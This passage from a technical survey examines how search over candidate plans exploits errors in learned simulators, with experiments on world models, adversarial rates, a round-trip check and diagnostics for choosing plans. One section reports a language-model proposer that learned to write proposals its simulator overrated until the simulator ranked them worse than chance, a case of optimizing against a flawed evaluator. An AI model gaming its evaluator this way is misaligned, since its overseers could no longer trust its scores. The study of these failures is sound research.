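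Ordinary random error would produce the same pattern as a search that has found the simulator's blind spots. Suppose the opponents are about to take one of the agent's centres whatever it does, and the simulator has an independent 50% chance of missing this attack for each candidate plan. With ten candidates, there is a 99.9% chance that it misses the attack for at least one, and the agent will tend to choose such a plan. Adding candidates therefore tends to improve the forecast for the chosen plan, even though the agent always loses the centre.

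The formulas for normally distributed errors give the same result. If the candidates' true gains have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the prediction errors have a standard deviation of 1, the candidate with the highest predicted gain out of 32 has a predicted gain about 2.1 above average and a true gain about 0.08 above average. An experiment with 200 starting boards could easily miss a gain that small.

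The success with known orders also counts against extremal selection as the main cause. The simulator judged these candidates well once it had the opponents' orders, so the candidates weren't beyond what it had learned. They also came from a program that imitates people, and the simulator was trained on games between people. Extremal selection could still be part of the explanation, since harm from a few strange candidates could cancel a small benefit from the rest. The case for it would be stronger if the real gain fell as candidates were added. The comparison also doesn't show that the method works in play, because no player knows the opponents' orders in advance.

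### Ranking that becomes worse than chance

*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that search can exploit a language-model simulator. The researchers trained a language model to propose changes to how other language models learn. The training needed tens of thousands of scores, but testing one proposal in a real experiment could take about 45 hours on a high-end graphics processor. They therefore gave GPT-6-Sol the results of 100 real experiments and used it as the simulator, to predict how much each new proposal would help.

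The proposer then learned to write proposals that the simulator rated highly. After 16 training steps, the simulator ranked the better of two proposals first 72% of the time. After 128 steps, it did so only 37% of the time, which is worse than chance. The simulator and its 100 records were the same at both points, so only the proposals had changed.

If the simulator's errors came from the same distribution for every proposal, regardless of quality, it would rank two proposals correctly at least half the time, as long as the errors didn't affect which proposals it compared. Here they did, because training favours overrated proposals. Very heavy-tailed random error could therefore also make its rankings worse than chance, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang found among top scorers.

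One case, however, points to a specific recurring error. The simulator rated a change to the training method of NanoChat, a small language model, between +0.7 and +1.25 on a standardized scale, but its real effect was −1.46. By step 64, this change made up 79% of the proposals for NanoChat, up from 30%. In a parallel run, the researchers carried out some of the top-rated proposals and added the real results to the simulator's records. The change's share then fell to 8%, and ranking accuracy after 128 steps was 61%.

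Training against a flawed simulator still helped for a while. After 96 steps, a proposer trained with a fixed set of 200 records improved new models by an average of 0.0148 bits per byte of text. Without this training, the same proposer made them worse by 0.0079. Adding results for top-rated proposals during training, while keeping the total at 200 experiments, raised the improvement to 0.0171.

### When simulation helps an agent

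A poor result with a simulator doesn't prove that its predictions were wrong, because the agent may have used it badly. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let agents try out actions in an exact copy of the environment. Most of the models outside the GPT-5 family did worse on average with the copy than without it. The researchers attribute this to agents simulating at the wrong moments, misreading the results or failing to act on them.

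More accurate predictions helped Wu's web agent. Further training of its simulator raised the share of predicted page changes that were correct from 49% to 73%, and the agent's success rate rose from 12.1% to 14.3%. The comparison is between two simulators, so it doesn't show how the agent would perform without one.

Ko and colleagues made that comparison on 17 machine-learning competitions. Without a simulator, their agent's submissions beat an average of 45.4% of the human entries. Choosing the best of four programs by predicted score raised this to 50.2%, a gain of 4.8 points with a standard error of 3.3. A version that gave a bonus to programs with uncertain predictions reached 52.1%. This bonus would be risky if the agent had to rely on the predictions, but the agent ran each program it chose. Choosing an overrated program wasted time, but if the agent passed over an underrated one,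 it would never find out how good that program was.

Most of the benefit came from avoiding failures. Ko's team saved 153 moments from earlier searches and generated four programs at each. Picking one at random produced a valid submission 26.1% of the time. Picking at random among the programs the simulator predicted would work, or taking the one most likely to run without an error if it predicted that none would, raised this to 41.9%. It also raised the average share of human entries beaten from 10.9% to 16.4%. Choosing the program with the best predicted score added only 0.7 points, less than its standard error of 0.8. Running all four programs and choosing by their real validation scores would have added another 2.7 points. At 80 of the 153 moments, the simulator predicted that none of the four programs would work, so there were no predicted scores to rank.

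## What longer search does to plans made in latent simulators

A language model trained against a fixed simulator eventually wrote proposals that the simulator ranked less accurately than chance. Something similar can happen during the search for a single plan. Latent simulators are convenient for studying this because researchers can stop the search after any round, execute the current plan, and see when further searching starts to make the plan worse. Tian and colleagues did this with several publicly released simulators.

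### Executing the plan after every round

In the main task, Wall, an agent has to get from one room to another through a door. The simulator, DINO-WM, predicts the image features and the agent's position after each block of five actions, and a plan has five blocks. The cross-entropy method searches for a plan over 30 rounds. In each round, it simulates 300 plans and refits its sampling distribution to the 30 with the lowest predicted cost.

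The agent normally executes the mean of the last distribution. Tian and colleagues instead executed the mean after every round, always from the same starting point in the reference environment. They also computed each mean's true cost, which measures the distance to the goal from the state the agent actually reached, not from the predicted state.

Across 148 Wall problems, the success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds of search, then fell to 39% after 30 rounds and 28% after 60. The predicted cost kept falling through round 30, but the true cost rose after round 11.

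The decline was much smaller on two other tasks, for which the researchers used the LeWM simulator and 200 problems each. On Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, success fell from 68% to 64%. On TwoRoom, another navigation task, it fell from 80% to 77%. Each starting figure is the best of 30 rounds, picked in hindsight, so it is probably slightly too high, just as the winning plan's score is. This can't account for the 17-point fall on Wall.

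Both simulators are deterministic, so sampling noise played no part.

### Problems solved and then lost

To measure how often a search gives up a working plan, Tian and colleagues define a planner's adversarial rate:

adversarial rate = (problems solved after some round but not by the final plan) / (problems solved after some round).

On Wall, the search had a working plan at the end of at least one round for 122 of the 148 problems. The final plan failed on 64 of these 122 (52%).

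The researchers measured this rate for thirteen combinations of simulator, task and planner. Besides the cross-entropy method, they tested model predictive path integral control (MPPI), which averages all the sampled plans and gives more weight to those with lower predicted costs. Seven combinations lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%. The seven include both planners and all three simulators, so no single model or search method is responsible. The rate also depended on the task. With DINO-WM, the cross-entropy method lost half of its solved problems on Wall, but none on PushT or the maze task PointMaze.

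A high adversarial rate doesn't by itself prove that longer search makes plans worse. Suppose that after every round the plan has an independent 60% chance of working. Over 30 rounds, nearly every problem gets solved at least once, and the final plan fails on 40% of them, so the adversarial rate is 40% even though the success rate never declined. On Wall, plans from the best round solved about 83 problems and plans from the last round solved 58. That is a net loss of about 25 problems, compared with the 64 included in the adversarial rate.

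The rate does show that the simulator rated the wrong plan as better. In every case where the researchers could compare predicted costs (61 problems on Wall and 21 on Cube), the failing plan had a lower predicted cost than the working plan it replaced.

Other experiments found that longer searches help, even on Wall. Zhang and Li used a separately trained version of DINO-WM and executed a single plan without replanning. The plan succeeded 16% of the time after 5 rounds of 64 candidates and 65% of the time after 30 rounds of 300. Jia and colleagues, who used simulators from the same release, attribute most failures on Wall to plans the search never tried. The difference in training may explain the disagreement. Comparing only a short search with a long one would also miss any peak in between.

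### What the simulator can still distinguish

Late in a search, the simulator's ranking of candidates becomes much less reliable. Tian and colleagues executed 50 candidates from a round on Wall and compared their predicted costs with their true ones. After 10 rounds, the true difference in cost between two candidates was on average 85% as large as the predicted difference. After 20 rounds, it was only 44% as large.

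This percentage plays the same role as the shrinkage factor h. If the errors are unrelated to the true costs, a fall from 0.85 to 0.44 means that the error variance has grown about sevenfold relative to the variance of the true costs. This could happen because the search has reached plans with larger errors, or because the surviving candidates are now so similar that even small errors can change their ranking.

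Zhang and Li found a related pattern in the last round of their searches. After a short search on Wall with DINO-WM, the candidate with the lowest predicted cost succeeded 23% of the time, compared with 3% for a random candidate from the same round. After the long search, the figures were 65% and 63%. The simulator's predictions had led the long search to a much better group of plans, but picking the plan with the lowest predicted cost from that group was barely better than picking one at random.

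Gradient-based planners, which repeatedly adjust the actions to lower the predicted cost, run into the same problem. If the predicted cost is the true cost minus an amount e(a) by which the simulator flatters the plan, the direction of improvement splits into two parts:

−∇C_predicted(a) = −∇C_true(a) + ∇e(a).

A planner that follows the slope of the simulated cost is following the sum of two slopes, that of the true cost and that of the simulator's error. Following the first makes the plan better, and following the second makes the simulator more wrong about it. The error's slope can be the larger of the two even when the error itself is tiny. For example, an error of 0.01·sin(1000a) for an action a never exceeds 0.01, but its slope can reach 10. If the true cost has a slope of 1, an error slope that steep determines which way the planner moves.

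*CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of longer search at 720 saved moments in AntMaze, a task in which a simulated four-legged robot walks through a maze. The actual distance from the planner's target fell from 25.3 to 23.0 over the first ten gradient steps, then was 22.8 after 30 steps and 23.4 after 90. The predicted distance kept falling, and the gap between predicted and actual distance nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7.

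They then tested how well the same simulator could rank plans from different sources. At each of 300 moments, they gave it eight plans from separate gradient searches and eight recorded action sequences from similar situations. For the recorded sequences, predicted and actual results had a rank correlation of 0.41, and the simulator picked the best of the eight 27% of the time. For the optimized plans, the correlation was −0.03, and it picked the best one 12% of the time, about the same as chance.

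Better ranking didn't lead to better choices, because the recorded sequences were matched to the robot's starting situation but not to its goal. The sequence the simulator picked ended up 30.1 from the target on average, compared with 24.3 for its pick among the optimized plans. When the simulator chose among 100 proposals from a model that also received the goal, with no gradient steps, the result was 20.2 from the target on the original 720 moments, closer than gradient search got at any of the lengths tested.

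### Why simple safeguards miss these plans

If a search exploits unusual actions, an obvious safeguard is to keep every action within the range found in the training data. Tian and colleagues tried this with the cross-entropy method:

| Task | Final success, no limit | Final success, limited actions | Adversarial rate, no limit | Adversarial rate, limited actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 39% | 52% | 52% | 37% |
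| Cube | 64% | 61% | 16% | 16% |
| TwoRoom | 77% | 70% | 7% | 1% |

The limit helped on Wall, but the search still lost more than a third of the problems it had solved. On Cube, where the failing plans combine ordinary actions, the limit did not change the adversarial rate. The low adversarial rate on TwoRoom is misleading because the limited search lost fewer solutions partly by finding fewer. The success and adversarial rates imply that it found a working plan for only about 141 of the 200 problems, compared with 165 without the limit.

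Another safeguard is to compute a warning score for each plan and reject the suspicious ones. The researchers tested such scores on problems that the search had solved after some round, comparing later plans that still worked with later plans that had started to fail. They report the AUROC, the chance that a random failing plan gets a more suspicious score than a random working one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

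| Score | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance of the predicted end state from the training data | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best of several other novelty scores | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Largest planned action | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Share of actions outside the training range | 0.63 | 0.56 |

The first three scores use only the simulator's prediction and range from 0.46 to 0.63. They do badly because the search has selected plans that the simulator predicts will succeed, whether or not they work. The last two scores use the actions themselves, which helps a little on Wall, where the failing plans contain oversized actions.

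Warning signals work better on plans that no search has optimized. The three signals from Hansen and Wang tracked prediction error well on recorded video sequences. In *MEND*, Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) tested another signal on public DINO-WM simulators. They added noise to the features of real next states and trained a network to estimate how to remove it. The network estimates how far a simulator's prediction would have to move to become a state that could really follow the current one, and a large correction is treated as a warning.

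On held-out recordings, this signal had an AUROC of 0.80 for Wall and 0.69 for PointMaze. These figures are only loosely comparable with the planning scores, because Alrasheed and colleagues counted a prediction as wrong if its error was above the median, whether or not that error would have made a plan fail.

### Wrong labels in the training data

The failures on Wall came mainly from a mistake in the training data. Each recording contains images and the agent's stored position. In the images, the agent moves two units for every unit of action, but the stored positions change by only one. DINO-WM learned both rates, so it predicts half the change in position that an action causes.

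Suppose the goal is 20 units away and actions that add up to 10 would get the agent there. Using the stored positions, the planner calculates that it needs actions that add up to 20, which would carry the agent 40 units or into a wall. Tian and colleagues found that the failing plans exploited the mistake with oversized actions like these.

The simulator's validation loss was normal, as expected if the validation labels contained the same mistake. To find out how much the labels mattered, the researchers trained the simulator further on corrected positions. The final plan's success rate rose from 39% to 82%, and the adversarial rate fell from 52% to 5%. When they read the corrected positions from the images, without consulting the reference environment, the success rate reached 85%.

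Extra training alone could not explain the improvement. On 50 problems, further training with the original labels gave a success rate of 42%, while the same training with corrected labels gave 84%.

This error doesn't fit neatly into either kind of fixed error described so far. It grows in proportion to the action, so it isn't patternless, and the simulator is wrong about ordinary recorded movements too, so it isn't purely extrapolation error. The search made the error worse by choosing actions larger than those in the data, which may be why limiting the actions helped on Wall but didn't solve the problem. More recordings with the same mistake would not have helped. The diagnosis covers only DINO-WM on Wall, and the losses on Cube and on Reacher, a task with a two-jointed arm, must have other causes.

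### The round-trip check

Tian and colleagues also developed a repair that leaves the simulator unchanged. It uses the fact that a plan specifies its actions, so the planner can test whether the predicted movement matches them. For each candidate plan, this round-trip check works as follows:

1. The simulator predicts the state after each block of five actions.
2. A small network looks at each pair of consecutive predicted states and estimates the sum of the five actions between them. The researchers trained it on real recordings.
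3. The planner compares this estimate with the sum of the actions in the plan. The mismatch r is the squared difference, averaged over the blocks.
4. The planner adds λr to the plan's predicted cost and ranks the candidates by the total.

The weight λ makes the penalty's spread across the current candidates a fixed multiple of the spread of their predicted costs. Suppose a failing plan has a predicted cost of 0.10 and a mismatch of 0.5, while a working plan has a predicted cost of 0.25 and a mismatch of 0.1. With λ = 0.5, the totals are 0.35 and 0.30, so the agent now chooses the working plan. The check only has to penalize failing plans enough to outweigh the simulator's mistaken preference for them, which doesn't require identifying every failing plan.

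The network estimates the sum because two states don't reveal the individual actions. An agent that moves 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 ends up in the same place as one that moves 5, 0, 5, 0, 0 if nothing is in the way. Seo, Kim and Kwak (2026), in *ACID*, had earlier proposed a penalty that compares individual actions. When each prediction covers five actions, such a penalty also lowers the scores of working plans for differences that the states can't show. On TwoRoom, a network predicted the sums almost perfectly, but its predictions of individual actions were no better than always guessing their average. In Tian and colleagues' tests on Wall, a penalty on individual actions raised success from 39% to 64%, while the penalty on sums raised it to 76%.

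The table shows the final plan's success for all thirteen combinations. For MPPI, the adversarial rate refers to the average plan, while the success rates refer to a sampled plan, which is what the released planner executes.

| Simulator | Task | Planner | Adversarial rate without check | Success without check | Success with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Wall | MPPI | 68% | 24% | 55% |
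| DINO-WM | Wall | CEM | 52% | 39% | 76% |
| LeWM | Reacher | CEM | 47% | 37% | 41% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | MPPI | 32% | 56% | 94% |
| LeWM | Cube | MPPI | 17% | 62% | 72% |
| LeWM | Cube | CEM | 16% | 64% | 79% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | CEM | 14% | 71% | 75% |
| LeWM | PushT | CEM | 8% | 82% | 81% |
| LeWM | TwoRoom | CEM | 7% | 77% | 81% |
| LeWM | TwoRoom | MPPI | 7% | 86% | 80% |
| JEPA-WM | PushT | CEM | 6% | 67% | 52% |
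| DINO-WM | PushT | CEM | 0% | 92% | 88% |
| DINO-WM | PointMaze | CEM | 0% | 100% | 92% |

The check raised success in all seven combinations with high adversarial rates, though the small gains, such as the one on Reacher, may be due to chance. Reacher's actions are joint torques, whose effects don't simply add up within a block, so their sum summarizes the movement poorly. In the six combinations with low rates, the check brought no significant gain, and success fell in five. On PointMaze, the planner solved all 50 problems without the check and 46 with it.

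The researchers therefore recommend measuring the adversarial rate on about 50 problems before adding the check. At 30 rounds per problem, this requires 1,500 executions, each from an exactly restored starting point. This is easy in a physics engine but would be laborious on a real robot.

Stopping the search early was less effective than using the check. On Wall, stopping at the round that turned out to be best gave 56% success, compared with 76% for the full search with the check. Tripling the number of candidates per round without the check gave 45%. But searching for too long can still lower success even with the check. Doubling the number of rounds on Wall to 60 reduced it from 76% to 65%.

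An ensemble helped, but less than the check did. The researchers trained four more predictors for Wall and penalized plans on which these and the original disagreed, which raised success to 61%. The gain may have been limited because the new predictors learned from the same mislabelled positions.

Replanning can hide the problem. The released procedure for Wall stops each search after ten rounds, before the plans get worse, and lets the agent plan again after executing the first plan. When the agent planned twice, it succeeded 88% of the time without the check and 89% with it. On Cube, with replanning, the check still raised success from 70% to 81%.

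However, reading actions back from predictions doesn't work as a general error detector. When Alrasheed and colleagues tried it on recorded actions in Wall, the AUROC was 0.49. They point out that the simulator receives the action as input, so even its wrong predictions usually agree with that action. The check probably helps planners because a long search finds the exceptions, such as oversized actions that don't match the predicted movement.

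### Actions the predictor prefers to the recorded one

A simulator can rank a wrong action above the right one even very close to its training data. In *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) took recorded steps from four tasks and treated each recorded outcome as the goal. The recorded action reaches that goal exactly, so a perfect simulator would rank no other action above it.

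For each step, the researchers made one small change to the recorded action, in the direction that most reduced the predicted distance to the recorded outcome. They tested 10,000 steps per task with each of two simulators, LeWM and SMWM. In several settings, a substantial share of the altered actions had a smaller predicted distance than the recorded action, even for the largest change tested. The researchers then executed 1,000 of these actions per setting from the original starting state. On average, the results missed the recorded outcome in every setting, and larger changes missed it by more.

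A simple error can produce this preference. Suppose an action a moves an object by 2a, but the simulator predicts 2a + 0.1. The recorded action of 1 moved the object by 2, but the simulator predicts 2.1. It predicts exactly 2 for an action of 0.95, so a search for the action that best matches the recorded movement selects 0.95, although that would move the object by only 1.9.

Almost any imperfect simulator will therefore prefer some nearby action to the recorded one, and executing a different action will usually give a different result. Such cases are unsurprising, and their importance for planning depends on how far the preferred action misses. The experiment does show that a search can start following the simulator's errors without going far from the data.

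Wang and colleagues used the same comparison to improve training. At each training step, their method finds the altered actions and penalizes the simulator if it predicts the recorded outcomes better from those actions than from the recorded ones, on average over a batch. The largest benefit was for SMWM on a strict version of TwoRoom, where the agent must pass through the doorway without touching a wall. Success rose from 82% to 96% with replanning, and from 26% to 67% with a single plan.

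The other gains with replanning ranged from 0.2 to 6.2 percentage points. They are hard to interpret because the researchers evaluated only one trained simulator per setting and varied only the planner's random seed. In the PushT experiment by You and colleagues, retraining a simulator with a different seed changed the success rate by up to 14 points.

A control experiment with 5% of the training data suggests that the direction of the altered actions matters. On Cube, SMWM succeeded 65% of the time without the new penalty, 67% when the researchers altered actions in random directions, and 74% when they altered them in directions the simulator scored as better. Executing these higher-scoring actions and adding the real outcomes to the training data also improved planning more than doing the same with random changes of equal size.

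## How to measure which error misled the choice

When a chosen plan does worse than predicted, an engineer can narrow down the cause by simulating the plan again, executing it, and comparing it with other plans. Simulating it again should come first because it is the safest step and uses the fewest resources.

### Splitting the gap

Suppose an agent simulates each of 100 plans once and estimates the chance of success from each rollout. The winning plan scores 0.92. An engineer simulates it 50 more times with new random seeds, and the scores average 0.78. In 100 executions the plan succeeds 40 times, so its measured value is 0.40. The gap of 0.52 then splits into two parts:

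first score − executed value = (first score − fresh average) + (fresh average − executed value)

0.92 − 0.40 = (0.92 − 0.78) + (0.78 − 0.40) = 0.14 + 0.38

The split is exact because the fresh average cancels out. The 0.14 is sampling luck, which disappeared when the engineer drew new rollouts. The 0.38 is fixed error, including any offset shared by all plans. Both figures are estimates. With 95% confidence, 50 rollouts with a standard deviation of 0.15 give the average to within about 0.04, and 100 executions give the success rate to within about 0.10. With a deterministic simulator, the sampling part is always zero.

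The average of fresh rollouts must exclude the rollout that got the plan selected. If the engineer averaged that rollout with nine new ones, a tenth of its luck would remain in the result. Researchers who evolve large collections of robot controllers face the same problem. *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (2023) warns that scoring each controller only once can fill the final collection mostly with lucky ones. To measure this effect, *Benchmarking Quality-Diversity Algorithms on Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) re-evaluates every controller that was kept and reports how far the scores drop.

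To find out which error changed the choice, the engineer also has to test the runner-up, because the larger error isn't necessarily the one responsible. Suppose the runner-up first scored 0.88, averages 0.83 over fresh rollouts, and succeeds 75% of the time when executed. Without sampling luck, it would have won by 0.83 to 0.78. Without fixed error, it would have won by 0.80 to 0.54. The winner was therefore chosen only because both errors were present, even though fixed error makes up almost three quarters of its gap.

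Luck can also distort the results of executing candidates. In *How Much Can Best-of-N Help a World Action Model?*, Gao, Cao and colleagues (2026) executed sixteen candidate movements from each of 84 restored moments in a simulated kitchen, then left a partly random robot policy to finish the task. Choosing the candidate with the best single outcome seemed to raise the success rate by 10.2 points. When the researchers chose using three outcomes per candidate and scored the choice on a fourth, the gain was 0.9 points. So the ten-point gain that Yuan and colleagues found by executing each candidate once was probably mostly luck too.

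Three outcomes are too few to choose reliably, so a better selector could gain more than 0.9 points. On a second benchmark, Gao and colleagues used 17 outcomes per candidate and estimated that 24% to 52% of the apparent gain was real for the same policy. The candidates in these tests were nearly identical. When the researchers shifted the movements by up to about 10 centimetres, at least 67% of the apparent gain remained, so the method can detect real differences.

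### Prediction, scoring rule and shared offset

The engineer can split the fixed error further by applying the scoring rule to the real outcomes. If the real outcomes score 0.45 on average, 0.33 of the fixed error comes from the difference between predicted and real outcomes, and 0.05 comes from the scoring rule.

Zhang and Li made this comparison for the last candidates of a short search. They scaled regret so that 0 means always picking the best candidate and 1 means doing no better than random. For the JEPA-WM simulator on PointMaze, replacing predicted outcomes with real ones cut regret from 0.61 to 0.06, so most of the regret came from prediction errors. On PushT, regret fell only from 0.58 to 0.53, so most of it came from the scoring rule.

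If the scoring rule misjudges a slightly blurred prediction of a correct outcome, this split counts the mistake as prediction error. The measurements in *Where World Models Break* (2026) have a similar limit. They rely on a small network that reads physical positions from a simulator's features. The network is accurate on real states but may be less accurate on predicted ones, so the paper attributes the measured error to the simulator and the network together.

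Part of the fixed error may also be harmless because all the candidates share it. In *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) executed 128 candidates from each starting state. Between 35% and 83% of the variance in the simulators' cost errors came from a constant shared by all candidates from the same state. Further training on the Cube task cut one simulator's prediction error by 23% but didn't improve the plans selected with it.

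To measure the error that can mislead the choice, Lu and colleagues shift and rescale the predicted costs to fit the true ones as closely as possible. Neither step changes the order of the plans, so only the remaining error can affect which plan is chosen. If the largest remaining error is D, the chosen plan's true cost is at most 2D above the best plan's, because at worst the simulator underestimates the chosen plan's cost by D and overestimates the best plan's by D. Across 18 combinations of simulator, task and training method, reductions in a closely related measure had a rank correlation of 0.82 with better selection, compared with 0.61 for reductions in ordinary prediction error.

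### Ordinary fixed error or extrapolation error

The engineer has to execute other plans to separate patternless fixed error from extrapolation error, because neither re-simulation nor a single execution can do so. The invented figures below compare the winning plans from many searches with plans drawn at random and with familiar plans that have equally high scores.

| Plans executed | Fresh average | Executed value | Overestimate |
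|---|---|---|---|
| Random proposals | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Familiar plans with high scores | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| Winners | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.38 |

The random proposals suggest a shared offset of about 0.05. The familiar plans are overestimated by another 0.07, as expected if high scores come partly from random error. The winners have the same scores as the familiar plans but are overestimated by a further 0.26, which points to extrapolation error. If the familiar plans had also been overestimated by 0.38, unfamiliarity would not explain the winners' error.

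The comparison can mislead if unfamiliar plans are truly worse on average. Suppose familiar plans are worth 0.55 on average and unfamiliar ones 0.15, with the same spread of values and errors. If patternless error inflates a high-scoring familiar plan by 0.07, the shrinkage formula gives an inflation of about 0.23 for an unfamiliar plan with the same score. The engineer can check for this by executing unfamiliar plans chosen without regard to their scores. Patternless error should average out among them, leaving only the offset. Extrapolation error usually appears as a larger average error or a wider spread.

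A measure of familiarity has to account for the actions and the starting situation, because a failing plan's predicted end state can look ordinary. In the simulated kitchen RoboCasa, Jia and colleagues measured how far each candidate's actions were from the nearest recorded sequence. Prediction error grew with this distance (rank correlations were 0.39 for one simulator and 0.56 for another).

Their Metaworld results give nearly the same comparison as the table, but with costs instead of success rates. The candidate that the planner ranked best had a median predicted cost of 0.32 and a real one of 0.63. The best-scoring of 100 recorded action sequences had a predicted cost of 0.41 and a real one of 0.30. The simulator underestimated the cost of the plan from the search but not of the recorded one. Unfamiliarity may not be the only reason, because the search chose from 4,500 candidates instead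 of 100, which also gave ordinary error more chances to mislead the choice.

### Reading the curves as candidates are added

Plotting the winner's scores against the number of candidates, N, gives further evidence of which error misled the choice. The table uses the earlier examples of normally distributed error and of fast pushes, in which a random pick is worth about 0. Each cell lists the averages for 10, 100 and 1,000 candidates.

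| Error | First score | Fresh average | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | 2.18, 3.55, 4.58 | 1.09, 1.77, 2.29 | 1.09, 1.77, 2.29 |
| Patternless fixed error | 2.18, 3.55, 4.58 | 2.18, 3.55, 4.58 | 1.09, 1.77, 2.29 |
| Extrapolation error | 1.54, 2.51, 3.24 | 1.54, 2.51, 3.24 | 1.22, 0.42, −1.72 |

If sampling noise misled the choice, the average of fresh samples will be close to the plan's true value. If either kind of fixed error did, the average will stay close to the first score, and the error can be detected only by comparing that average with the true value.

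A flat true value may mean that the errors are much larger than the real differences between plans, that the plans are all equally good, or that harm from a few strange plans cancels a benefit from the rest. A curve for the candidate with the best real outcome can rule out the second explanation. In the tests by Lu and colleagues, this curve kept improving as they added candidates, while the curve for the simulator's choice levelled off.

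If the chosen plan's true value rises and then falls back towards that of a random pick, the cause could be extrapolation or heavy-tailed independent error. If the heavy tails are in the sampling noise, the winner's average over fresh samples will be far below its first score. If they are in the fixed error, the curves look the same as for extrapolation, and only the comparison with familiar plans can help distinguish the two.

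If the chosen plan's true value is lower than that of a random pick from the same candidates, the proof given earlier rules out independent error. This doesn't prove that extrapolation misled the choice, because the worse plans may have noisier scores, or the simulator may misjudge ordinary plans. When Zhang and Li used a simulator to choose among recorded action sequences on Metaworld, the chosen sequence had about twice the regret of a random pick.

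An engineer can get clean curves by executing one fixed set of candidates and letting the simulator choose from random subsets of it, since a larger search would change the kinds of candidates as well as their number. Jia and colleagues used subsets on Metaworld, with 30 recorded sequences for each of 168 tasks. A random sequence solved 45% of the tasks. With all 30 available, at least one sequence worked in 95% of tasks. Choosing by real outcomes solved 80%, while the DINO-WM simulator's choice solved 50%, down from a peak of 54% with smaller subsets. That four-point drop is too small to be evidence of extrapolation.

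In the third of tasks where the simulator ranked the sequences worst, the success rate fell from 42% with one sequence to 32% with thirty. The researchers had sorted the tasks by ranking quality, which made some decline expected, so the drop alone doesn't show that selection did harm.

### How many executions it takes

Executing the plans takes the most effort. *RoboLab* (2026) calculates that if a plan works about half of the time, ten trials give its success rate to within about 30 percentage points and 100 trials to within about 10. The survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) also gives about 100 real trials for a margin of ten points, and reports that one team's standard is 50 trials on hardware and 200 in a physics engine. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025), by Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, reports that most robot studies run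 only 20 to 40 trials.

Large errors take fewer trials to detect. In the first example, the engineer wants to know whether a plan with a fresh average of 0.78 works that often. If it did, six or fewer successes in twelve executions would happen only 3% of the time. If the true rate were 0.40, this would happen 84% of the time, so twelve executions would usually expose the fixed error.

Telling the two kinds of fixed error apart takes more executions. By a standard calculation, with 5% significance and 80% power, separating the winners' success rate of 0.40 from the familiar plans' 0.66 takes about 57 executions per group. Smaller differences require many more. *Physical AI* (2026) gives a figure of 356 per group for separating 0.6 from 0.7, and notes that robot trials may be correlated because they share a setup or an operator, in which case even more are needed.

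These executions should cover many different plans, because executing one winning plan 57 times gives a precise value for that plan but little information about the search that found it. In a physics engine, the adversarial rate is a useful first check.

Cheap simulations can replace some of the real trials. Badithela and colleagues run a robot policy in many simulated scenes, repeat a random few of them on the real robot, and correct the simulated average:

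estimated value = average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) over the paired trials

This saved 20% to 25% of the hardware trials. However, the correction is valid only for cases like those in the pairs. In the example above, pairs drawn from random proposals would lower the winners' predicted value by only 0.05, although it is 0.38 too high. Correcting the winners' scores therefore requires executing winners.

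### When execution is unsafe

Re-simulating a plan carries no physical risk, so the engineer can always measure the error from random sampling. The engineer can partly estimate the simulator's systematic error by simulating plans from recordings the simulator hasn't trained on and comparing the predictions with what happened. This comparison can't measure how wrong the simulator is about a plan unlike any recording. For such a plan, a physics engine may be able to substitute for the real world if it models the relevant danger correctly.

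Kim and colleagues note that existing evaluations rely on evidence from outside the simulator's training data, such as a physics engine or real trials. They ask whether the training data alone can show that a simulator is fit to rank actions. If the data don't cover the actions, more simulation won't help. They point out that retraining a simulator on its own videos adds no evidence, so the missing cases have to come from recordings of executed actions. Until someone collects these safely, the extrapolation error of an unfamiliar plan is unknown, and a high average score from fresh simulations is no reason to execute it.

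### Did the search fail or the scoring?

A plan can also fail because the search never tried a good one, in which case no error misled the choice. Jia and colleagues test for this with a known solution, usually the recorded actions that produced the goal image. After a failure, they run this solution through the simulator and compare its predicted cost with those of the candidates. If the known solution has the lowest cost, the planner would have chosen it if the search had tried it, so they call the case a search failure. Otherwise they call it a scoring failure, which includes errors in the prediction as well as in the scoring rule.

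| Task | Simulator | Failed plans | Search failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | DINO-WM | 34 | 29 |
| PushT | JEPA-WM | 28 | 23 |
| Wall | DINO-WM | 25 | 19 |
| Metaworld | DINO-WM | 67 | 0 |
| Metaworld | JEPA-WM | 85 | 0 |
| RoboCasa | DINO-WM | 15 | 0 |
| RoboCasa | V-JEPA-2-AC | 10 | 0 |

The predictions were at fault on Metaworld, where the scoring rule's AUROC was 0.94 on real outcomes but 0.54 on predicted ones. Within single tasks, the real-outcome cost correctly ordered 98% of pairs of a success and a failure, while the predicted cost correctly ordered only 25%. The 25% is below chance partly because the pairs include plans that the search had picked for their low predicted cost.

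A scoring label has a definite meaning whatever the errors are like. If the known solution has a real cost of 0, every candidate has a real cost of at least Δ, and one of them still looks at least as cheap, then their prediction errors must differ by at least Δ. The same reasoning limits regret. With real cost r and prediction error e, the chosen plan w has a predicted cost no higher than that of the truly best candidate b, so

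r(w) − r(b) ≤ e(b) − e(w).

This leads to the earlier bound on average regret, 2σ√(2 ln N), which assumes, among other things, that the errors average zero and are independent of the real costs. For 9,000 candidates, the bound is about 8.5σ. Under the same assumptions, a failure caused by missing candidates is guaranteed a 95% chance of getting the search label only if Δ is at least about 10σ. The researchers acknowledge that real simulators violate these assumptions, so they tested what the labels imply.

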